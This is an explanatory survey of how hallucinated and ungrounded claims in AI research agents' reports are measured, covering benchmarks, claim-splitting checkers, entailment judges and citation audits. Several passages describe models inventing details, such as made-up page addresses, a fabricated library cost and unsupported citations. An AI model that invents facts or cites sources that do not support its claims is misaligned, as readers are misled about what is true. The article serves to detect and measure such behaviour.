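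OpenAI's o3 model searched for pages supporting each answer and produced usable results for 1,142 questions. Of these, 137 were dropped because at least one page could not be downloaded, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. Human annotators then marked the passages that supported each part of a question and searched for more pages where the evidence fell short. The work took 14 annotators over 400 hours, and 830 questions remained.

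A collection of only useful pages would make searching too easy. Chen and colleagues therefore had a model break each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages from up to 100 search results for each simpler question. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors.

When the set of documents is fixed, researchers can measure the effect of the search tool separately from that of the model. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.12% with a search tool that matches meaning. On the live web, a change in the search engine could produce a similar gain, and an outside observer couldn't tell whether the search engine or the model had improved.

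A frozen collection can also guarantee that the evidence exists, so that missing evidence can't explain an invented answer. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.49% correctly, and human reviewers confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for longer texts. Its agents write briefs on the subjects of 63 research papers, and its 1,062 documents include every paper that those 63 cite. A content hash, a short code calculated from the documents, reveals any later change. The collection has full text for only 656 documents. For each of the others, the agent gets a title, an abstract and a snippet, which it might expand on with unsupported detail.

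Researchers still use frozen collections in late 2026. *CORE* (2026) tests its search method on all 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and also uses questions from that set to test the method on ClimbMix, an independently built web collection. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same search tools and a copy of the English Wikipedia from July 2026. They wanted to stop the sources from changing and to keep evidence records that others could audit.

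Their results also show why a score from a frozen collection may not reflect how well the product people use performs. Qwen3.8 Max covered 47.94% of the expected content when it searched the frozen Wikipedia, but 36.53% when it used its own web search. The expected content came from Wikipedia, which gave the frozen collection an advantage. A collection made for one set of questions may also be too easy to search. When Chen and colleagues added web pages until theirs was nearly a hundred times as large, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with their best search tool fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. The larger collection did not change their conclusions about which systems were better, but they tested only two weak agents on it.

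BrowseComp-Plus is also limited as a test of unsupported detail because its annotators marked only the evidence for each question's short answer. A report on the same topic might contain a hundred other claims, and the marked passages would not cover most of them. A checker would have to compare those claims with everything the agent retrieved.

Most commercial research agents search the live web, where the only substitute for a frozen collection is to save a copy of each page when the agent reads it. A copy saved later can mislead because the page may have changed. Suppose that in May an agent invents a price of £4 million for Harwick's library, and in June the council adds the same figure to the page the agent cited. A checker who opens the page in July will find the claim supported. If the council instead deletes a figure that the agent copied correctly, the agent will seem to have invented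 it.

The copy should also contain only the text the model received. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave agents the first 512 tokens of each document, which is less than a page of print. For 13.5% of the questions, the documents containing the answer gave it only after that point. A checker with the full documents would credit the agent with evidence it never received.

### How much the evidence set changes the result

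Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic checkers on the same 786 facts from model-written biographies. Three people with access to the whole internet judged each fact, and the majority decided the verdict.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | Google results, usually from five searches per fact | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
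| BAFE, their own method | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search for each fact the page does not support | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore, published by Min and colleagues in 2023, gave verdicts that differed from the human majority on 236 of the 786 facts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to its narrow evidence. For instance, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked this as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not name the director, although the film's page does.

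More searching did not always help. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches up to five times as often per fact as BAFE but agreed with people less. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's searches often returned the same results, and that short web extracts could lack context and mislead the judge.

The checkers differed in how they process claims as well as in the evidence they use. BAFE and SAFE rewrite vague claims, for example by naming the film in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", while FActScore does not. SAFE also discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. The 19-point gap between FActScore and BAFE therefore cannot be due to evidence alone.

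The comparison also favours web search, because the human checkers used the web to judge whether each fact was true, and one page is often not enough to tell. If the task had been to expand Flaherty's Wikipedia page without adding any new facts, FActScore would have been right to reject the sentence about the director.

### Checking the trace and then the outside world

A checker that uses both the trace and the open web can keep the two questions apart. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which the company NashNova Research released in November 2026, applies this approach to 230 financial questions drawn from real users' requests. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and settings. The audit works as follows:

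1. A model splits each response into single factual claims and keeps their dates, units and other qualifiers. It leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations.
2. An auditor, which is also a model, searches the complete trace for support. Tool outputs, retrieved text and calculations on retrieved figures count. The agent's own plans, reasoning and restatements do not, so an invented figure in its notes cannot support the same figure in its report.
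3. The auditor decides whether outside evidence confirms the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. It can reuse reliable material from the trace, but if that is insufficient or contradictory it searches for more. It must open a source before relying on it, because search extracts count only as leads.
4. Before it refutes a claim, the auditor has to name a specific conflict about the same entity, period and unit. If it merely finds no support, the claim stays unverified.

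The two verdicts lead to four outcomes. The benchmark calls the second of these "verified but ungrounded".

| Outcome | Support in the trace | Outside evidence | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. |
| True but ungrounded | No | Confirms it | The cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and investors' required return. |
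| Unverified | No | Does not settle it | Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high. |
| Hallucinated | No | Refutes it | Shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6% since the start of the year. |

The inflation figure is wrong. The agent took it from someone's reading notes on *The Intelligent Investor*, but the book gives about 2.5%. The claim still counts as grounded because the error came from the source. Agents can also repeat false claims from their sources on much larger matters. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding one misleading document raised the average share of reports adopting its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

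In the Pop Mart case, the agent had retrieved a report that the shares were down 18% but contradicted it. The audit places this error in the same category as a false figure with no source. A developer would want to separate the two, since better searching could not have prevented the Pop Mart error.

Depending on the system, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the ungrounded claims proved true. The researchers count a claim as a hallucination only if outside evidence refutes it, arguing that counting every claim without trace support would wrongly flag these true ones.

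Under this rule, an invented detail doesn't count as a hallucination if nobody can check it. If no public page gives the cost of Harwick's library, no evidence can refute the agent's figure of £4 million, so the claim is classed as unverified. An agent could therefore invent details about obscure subjects and still have a low hallucination rate. The researchers partly address this by also reporting an "unconfirmed rate", which adds the unverified claims to the refuted ones. For Claude Opus 5.5 on a harness called DSH, the hallucination rate is 0.80% of claims and the unconfirmed rate is 9.37%.

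The unconfirmed rate is an upper limit on false additions, but it leaves out true additions that outside evidence confirms. Flagging those is a false alarm only if the aim is to count false statements. The best measure of ungrounded detail is the share of all claims that have no support in the trace, whether or not outside evidence confirms them.

Two systems at opposite ends of the range would rank differently depending on what is checked. A check for false claims would put GPT-6 Astra, running on OpenAI's Codex CLI, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on a harness called Pi. Only 0.9% of Astra's responses had a hallucinated claim, compared with 41.7% of DeepSeek's. But a check against the trace alone would put DeepSeek ahead, with support for 96.54% of its claims compared with 83.83% of Astra's. That check would miss that 14.78% of Astra's claims were true but ungrounded, compared with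 1.48% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's responses had about four times as many claims, which gave each response more chances to contain an error, but its error rate per claim was also higher.

Astra probably relied more on what it had learned in training. It made a median of three tool calls per response, compared with 20 for DeepSeek on Pi.

The harness also had a large effect on true but ungrounded claims. The researchers ran three models on the same three harnesses, with these shares of claims in that category:

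| Model | Codex CLI | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.20% | 15.45% | 34.97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.33% | 1.48% | 17.25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.28% | 12.18% | 46.91% |

Every model had its lowest share on Pi and its highest on DSH. After differences between questions were removed, the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in this share and the model explained 8.8%, so most of the variation came from neither alone. The share for Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 12% to 47% depending on the harness, so a result for that model is hard to interpret without the harness's name.

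The comparison does not show which part of a harness matters, because the harnesses differed in their tools, settings and instructions. On Pi, for example, the researchers told DeepSeek to search when needed and to cite the sources it consulted, but on DSH they passed it the question unchanged. Some of the difference in results may come from that instruction, which a developer could easily copy.

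The auditor found support in the trace for 0.96% of the claims made by Seed-2.1-pro on the Trae Work harness. The researchers had only a partial trace of that system, so the figure is weak evidence of what it had read.

Question difficulty also affected the results. On the two easier of the benchmark's four levels, about 36% of claims on average were true but ungrounded, compared with 13% to 16% on the two harder levels. All 18 configurations had a higher share of these claims on the easier questions, probably because models can answer many of them from memory. The same agents would therefore seem less well grounded on a test made up mostly of easy questions, even though they made false claims less often on those questions.

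## Checking a text against a known source, claim by claim

A known source is the easiest evidence to check against because the checker can judge every claim using a single document. The checker splits the text into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and drops any that no evidence could confirm or refute. For each remaining claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the source, decides whether it supports the claim, and records the passage so that someone else can review the verdict.

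### An expansion with ten claims

Suppose a researcher switches off an agent's web access, gives it this 60-word note about Harwick's library and asks for a longer, livelier version:

> Harwick's new library opened on 4 June 2019 on Mill Street. It replaced the old reading room on Church Lane. The building has two floors. The ground floor holds 12,000 books and the upper floor holds 8,000. The library is open six days a week and closes on Mondays. In its first year it lent 45,000 books to 6,000 members.

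The agent writes:

> Every town deserves a good library. Harwick's new library opened on Mill Street in June 2019, replacing the old reading room on Church Lane. A local firm designed the two-storey building, which cost £4 million. It holds 20,000 books and has a café. It is open seven days a week and lent 45,000 books in its first year. It has been a wonderful addition to the town, and anyone who loves reading should make time for a visit.

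Leaving out opinion and advice, the text makes ten claims:

| | Claim | Passage in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harwick's new library opened in June 2019. | "opened on 4 June 2019" | Stated |
| 2 | Harwick's new library is on Mill Street. | "on Mill Street" | Stated |
| 3 | Harwick's new library replaced the old reading room on Church Lane. | "replaced the old reading room on Church Lane" | Stated |
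| 4 | Harwick's new library has two storeys. | "The building has two floors" | Stated |
| 5 | A local firm designed Harwick's new library. | None | Added |
| 6 | Harwick's new library cost £4 million. | None | Added |
| 7 | Harwick's new library holds 20,000 books. | "The ground floor holds 12,000 books and the upper floor holds 8,000" | Follows by arithmetic |
| 8 | Harwick's new library has a café. | None | Added |
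| 9 | Harwick's new library is open seven days a week. | "open six days a week and closes on Mondays" | Contradicted |
| 10 | Harwick's new library lent 45,000 books in its first year. | "In its first year it lent 45,000 books" | Stated |

Factual precision is 5/10 (50%) if only claims stated in the source count as supported, and 6/10 (60%) if the checker also accepts the total of 20,000 books. The rate of added detail is 3/10 (30%) in either case. A total correctly calculated from the source is supported, so 60% is the better figure, but giving both shows readers how much the score depends on inference.

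A checker with only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, would report four unsupported claims here.

### Splitting the text into claims

The usual method of splitting comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a text and *C* is the source, then:

score = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

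A model's score is the average over all the texts it writes, leaving out requests that it declines.

Whole sentences are too coarse a unit to check. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports about five subclaims per sentence in two collections of summaries. In the Harwick text, four sentences contain checkable claims, and the note fully supports only the one about the opening. Scoring by sentence would therefore give 25%, although the note supports 60% of the claims.

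In the original study, a language model drafted the list of facts, one group of people corrected it and another group checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. Models can now do the work of both groups. The score still depends on three assumptions, set out in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Because facts are weighted equally, an invented price lowers the score by the same amount as an invented café.

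Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. This can be split into one claim for each state, and then further, down to "California exists".

Extra claims of this kind inflate precision because the source supports nearly all of them. Suppose a splitter adds four to the Harwick list: Harwick has a library, the library is new, it has opened, and it contains books. Precision rises from 6/10 to 10/14, or 71%, and the rate of added detail falls from 30% to 3/14, or 21%, although the agent's text has not changed. In general, if the source supports *s* of a text's *n* claims, adding *k* trivial supported claims changes precision from *s*/*n* to (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*), which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

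Splitting an unsupported claim can also raise the score, because the source often supports some of its parts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE, which reuses most of FActScore's splitting instructions, split a sentence about Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A source that only described the house as a Napoleonic museum would support two of these, so the sentence would score 50% instead of the zero it would get as a single claim.

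Splitting too little can also hide added details. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to accept unsplit statements when the evidence supported only part of them. If the Harwick splitter left "A local firm designed the two-storey building" whole, a judge might accept the entire sentence because the two floors are in the note, even though the local firm is not.

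Song and colleagues stop splitting when a claim describes a single event or state, along with the details of time, place or relation that identify it. They treat "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, which passes only if the evidence supports every part. This avoids trivial claims but changes the count. If the opening date and the street formed one claim, the Harwick text would have nine claims, a precision of 5/9 (56%) and a rate of added detail of 3/9 (33%). Two rates are therefore comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims.

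### Making each claim understandable alone

A claim can lose its meaning when it is taken out of the surrounding text. VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, shows the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that the model can replace pronouns. In the Harwick text, "It holds 20,000 books" can be checked once the model replaces "It" with "Harwick's new library".

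Lost qualifiers are harder to notice. Suppose the splitter shortens claim 10 to "Harwick's new library has lent 45,000 books". The note gives that figure only for the first year, so a careful judge would reject the shortened claim, even though the agent copied the fact correctly.

A splitter can also hide an unsupported detail by dropping it. If the agent had written that the library lent 45,000 books to children in its first year, the words "to children" would be unsupported. If the splitter dropped them, the note would support the remaining claim, and the check would miss the addition. Unsupported details can be as short as these two words, and a splitter may leave them out as unimportant.

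Web searches make the problem worse. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim leaves out the podcast and the topic, a search might find that he opposes regulating AI, and the claim would fail. In another example, a text describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter keeps only "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could confirm this claim from a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

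To detect lost context, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible and checked both versions. If the verdicts differed, the original claim had lost something important. They counted a claim as satisfactory if no context was missing or if the missing context did no harm. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of the claims from their own splitter, Claimify, were satisfactory, slightly more than the figure of about 78% for each of three other splitters.

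A splitter can also add information while trying to supply context. Metropolitansky and Larson ran the four splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o each time, and measured how well the claims matched the answers:

| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that the answer supports | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
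| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

About 11% of the claims DnD extracted went beyond the answer they came from. If a judge found no support for such a claim, it would count a detail added by the splitter as the agent's error.

More recent checks found few errors of this kind. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims and found one that misrepresented the original text and 13 that made no sense without it. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, had problems splitting 11 of 120 passages into claims, and correcting them barely changed the average score. *TriQua* (2026) writes each claim as a basic relation with separate qualifiers to avoid losing meaning. It keeps words such as "not" inside the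 relation, so dropping a qualifier cannot reverse the claim.

### Dropping what no evidence could settle

The Harwick text also contains three statements of opinion or advice: every town deserves a good library, this one has been a wonderful addition, and readers should visit. The note cannot support any of them. If the splitter kept all three, precision would fall from 60% to 46% (6/13).

FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as checkable. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted statements such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number." VeriScore instructs its model to ignore advice, opinion and fiction, so it found only 0.03 claims per sentence in short stories, compared with 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

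Because VeriScore is strict, it covered only 56.1% of the checkable details in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison. If an agent invents a detail that VeriScore leaves out of its list of claims, the agent's score doesn't fall. Researchers still use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it with GPT-5 as the main measure of factuality, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version with the same definition of a checkable claim. A newer model may cover more than GPT-4o did, but anyone who uses the method should measure its coverage.

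Claimify tries to remove less, and works in three stages:

1. Selection removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence and keeps the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", it should keep the two numbers and drop "iconic".
2. Disambiguation looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning and checks whether the context settles which is right.
3. Decomposition splits the clarified sentence into claims. It puts words inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see which words the agent did not write.

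If the context does not settle what a sentence means, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that each company did both or that each did one. This avoids judging the agent on a claim it may not have made, but it also leaves vague sentences unchecked. A published rate should therefore come with the number of discarded sentences.

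Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests that it did well on. They also did not measure how finely a method splits a text into claims, because they see no consistent benefit in finer splitting. The large differences in coverage are still informative, since they do not depend on small scoring choices.

### Finding the passage

The judge can read all of a 60-word note for every claim but has to search a long source, which takes much more work. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) report in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

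A judge may need only one passage to accept a claim, but must be confident that no other passage supports the claim before rejecting it. Some claims depend on several passages. For example, checking the total of 20,000 books requires both the sentence about the books on each floor and the sentence that gives the number of floors. If the search returned only the first, the judge could not rule out a third floor with more books.

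Search programs usually rank passages by how similar their wording or meaning is to the claim. This is a good way to find a passage, but a poor way to decide whether it supports the claim. The problem is easy to see if one counts how many of a claim's words also appear in the Harwick note:

| Claim | Words also in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick's new library is open seven days a week. | 8 of 9 (89%) | Contradicted |
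| Harwick's new library has two storeys. | 5 of 6 (83%) | Stated |
| Harwick's new library holds 20,000 books. | 5 of 6 (83%) | Follows by arithmetic |
| Harwick's new library has a café. | 5 of 6 (83%) | Added |

No overlap threshold separates the supported claims from the others, because the false claim about opening hours has the highest overlap. Min and colleagues found a similar error in a biography by Perplexity's search system, which named the baseball player Eric Hacker the International League's Pitcher of the Year. According to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week.

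Word overlap also misses paraphrases. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting claims, criticises a common overlap measure for not matching "X is large" with "X is big". A program that compares meanings can solve this problem by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses embeddings to score a claim *c* in an answer to a question *x*:

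*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)]₊

Here sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A claim scores highly if some retrieved document is close to both the question and the claim. The method then filters claims using a threshold set from examples labelled by a language model.

The threshold may work well on average, but the score measures only closeness. Embeddings would probably place "storeys" close to "floors", but they would also place a claim about a library's café close to a note about the library that doesn't mention one. Agents add details that are likely in the context, so the additions usually fit the topic, which makes similarity least useful for the claims this measurement is meant to catch.

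### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates three probabilities, which are that the first implies the second, that it contradicts the second and that it does neither. A checker typically accepts a claim if the probability that the source implies it is above 0.5. With the Harwick note as the first text, a good entailment model should label claim 4 as implied, claim 9 as contradicted and the café detail as neither.

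These models cost little to run but often fail when a claim contains several facts or when the evidence is spread over several sentences. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview in which one speaker reports that airlines blame delays on the weather and labour problems, and another accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To see the mistake, a checker has to separate the two excuses and connect remarks by two people. When Metropolitansky and Larson tested their splitters, an entailment model disagreed with their own verdicts on 32 of 80 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, whereas GPT-4o with written instructions disagreed on five.

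MiniCheck is a family of small models trained for this task. Each takes a document and a sentence and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. The models differ from earlier entailment models mainly in their training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then a document that included both. It then wrote another document that left out one of the sentences and so usually no longer supported the claim. Training on both documents teaches the models to notice when a necessary piece of evidence is missing.

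Tang and colleagues tested these models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of about 13,000 claims from ten datasets, each labeled by humans as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
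|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | Entailment model, 11 billion parameters | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment model, 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Trained checker, 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Trained checker, 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | General language model | 75.3% | $107 |

The largest entailment model was the least accurate, so training data mattered more than size. MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4 and cost less than 1/400 as much. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a later 7-billion-parameter version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, that outperformed much bigger models.

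Splitting sentences into facts before judging them did not reliably improve the verdicts. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4, while checking cost two to four times as much. The main reason to split a text is therefore to count and locate its unsupported details. MiniCheck gives a verdict without an explanation, so without splitting, a reviewer would learn that something in the sentence about the local firm was unsupported, but not what. It also compares a claim with each document separately and takes the highest score, so it can't combine evidence from two documents.

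General language models can read a longer source and follow detailed instructions. In FACTS Grounding, the judge receives the user's request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens and the whole response. A single unsupported claim fails the response. The Harwick text would fail even if the café were its only addition, so these verdicts can help rank models but can't be used to calculate the rate of added detail.

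The judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on responses that people had already labelled. When asked only whether a response as a whole was accurate, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the ungrounded responses. When it had to label each sentence and quote the evidence, it accepted 32%, but the share of grounded responses it wrongly rejected rose from 1% to 17%. Adding a second check reduced the share of ungrounded responses accepted to 18% but raised the share of grounded responses rejected to 39%.

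Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have favoured the prompt that was worst at finding unsupported detail. GPT-4o classified 85% of responses correctly when it judged them whole and 81% when it worked sentence by sentence. Most responses were grounded, so a judge could achieve high accuracy by accepting nearly everything. Jacovi and colleagues instead chose prompts with a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. They also averaged the results of several judges, because models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

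*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the current form of the test, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and a revised prompt. As before, a response also fails if it does not properly answer the request, because otherwise a model could score well with a vague sentence that says almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in the published results, 74.2%. About a quarter of its responses therefore failed, but the score does not measure what share of its claims were unsupported.

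A judge may also rely on what it already knows. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave models 300 claims with fixed evidence and allowed them to decline to give a verdict. When the researchers withheld the evidence annotators had collected for each claim, the systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. They may have used their memory or read too much into the unrelated material that remained. If the library were real, a judge that remembered the building's cost might accept a figure that the note does not contain.

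Larger judges did not do better in that study. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of the 300 claims correctly, while one with 27 billion from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger judges declined to give a verdict much more often and were no more accurate when they gave one. Newer models sometimes cost more with little benefit. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of long-document understanding, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each agreed with people on about 91% of judgements, but GPT-5.5 cost 3.2 cents per question, twice as much as GPT-5.4.

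### How current checkers compare

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the newest comparison, using the current version of LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. The five best systems on the benchmark's leaderboard in mid-November 2026 were "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The leader, nimble-v4-max, had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, the same as GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models.

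Progress has been modest since 2024. On the ten datasets that Tang and colleagues used, nimble-v4-max averages about 78%, three points above GPT-4's result. On one of them, ExpertQA, all the leading systems score about 60%.

Checkers with similar averages can make very different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three models on a sample of 2,992 claims. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a general language model.

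| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

At these rates, Reader A would accept on average 5.4 of the six supported claims and 1.3 of the four unsupported claims in a text like the Harwick one. Reader A would put the text's precision at about 67% and Reader C would put it at about 56%, while the true figure is 60%.

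The lenient decision models often missed a single wrong detail in a long, mostly correct summary, such as two sides swapped or a wrong quantity. Of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore caught 33, in several cases because it checked one sentence at a time. It was also sometimes too strict, rejecting fair paraphrases as well as claims over trivial missing details.

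One of GauntletScore's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones. A rule of this kind could easily reject the figure of 20,000 books in the Harwick text, because that number does not appear in the note. GauntletScore was also less accurate on longer sources, with a balanced accuracy of 81.0% for sources under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more.

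Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and the names of its three models secret. Others therefore cannot rerun the system, but they can check the score because Hobbs and Hinson have published its verdict on every claim. AI agents, not people, read the samples of errors, so the descriptions of typical mistakes are less certain than the counts.

### Recording the passage

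A verdict is much easier to review if the checker saves the passage it is based on. For claim 9, a reviewer who sees "closes on Mondays" beside "open seven days a week" can confirm the contradiction in seconds. For claim 7, the record should include the calculation, 12,000 + 8,000 = 20,000, as well as the passage.

The strictest prompts in Jacovi and colleagues' test require a quotation that fully supports the sentence. Another version also requests the closest passage when the source does not support a sentence. For the café, that passage might be the line about the building's two floors. The passage shows the reviewer what the judge considered, but it cannot prove that the rest of the source doesn't mention a café, so a reviewer who wants to confirm that the café was added still has to search the source.

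Judges can misquote, so a program should confirm that each recorded passage appears in the source. In the multi-step system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, two models propose quotations, and ordinary code checks them against the evidence. Another model then judges each quotation without seeing whether the proposer thought it supported or contradicted the claim.

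## Scoring citations in reports written from the web

A report written from the web may draw its claims from dozens of pages, so there is no single document to check it against. Some links no longer open, some claims are supported only by two pages read together, and others have no citation. A checker still splits the text into claims and judges each one, as it would with a single known source. But someone must first decide which pages count as evidence for a claim, and what to do when the checker can't read a page. Those decisions can change the score by 20 percentage points for the same report and pages.

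### From a link to a verdict

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, check each citation in five steps:

1. A program finds every link, footnote and numbered reference in the report and splits the text into sentences. It pairs each sentence with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it.
2. The program fetches each cited page.
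3. It tests whether the link returned readable content.
4. A language model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether the page is about the same topic as the claim.
5. A language model compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page. The claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain.

Suppose a report states that Harwick's library cost £4 million and links to the council's page about the library. The citation passes the first two tests because the link opens and the page is relevant, but it fails the third because the page doesn't give the cost.

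Pairing claims with links can itself introduce errors. If a passage has three sentences and one link at the end, the agent may have meant the link to cover all three or only the last. Applying the link to all three may test claims against a page the agent didn't take them from, while applying it only to the last may leave the first two unchecked.

Agents can also mix up citations when they combine notes. In one system that Hirsch and colleagues studied, each researcher agent's note has its own numbered list of references, so the same number can stand for different pages. In their instructions, Hirsch and colleagues warn human annotators not to confuse the lists. If the model that writes the report confuses them, the report will have a working link to the wrong page.

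Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, which newer ones have since replaced. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
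| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link tests failed, and almost 94% of its citations led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the citations supported the claim. The relevance of a cited page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

The exact percentages are less certain. The rule for pairing sentences with links and the decision to count uncertain cases as failures may each have lowered the support scores. The sample also seems small. The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but every model's success rate at producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one cites better than another.

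In a second experiment, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% with two calls to 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9% over the same range. The average drop was 42 percentage points. At every setting, over 92% of links opened and over 92% of pages were relevant, so these two easier tests would not have revealed the decline.

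Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also make more claims, and more obscure ones. If its passages are longer, the pairing rule will also apply each link to more sentences. Keeping the number of claims fixed would help separate these explanations.

### When the page does not open

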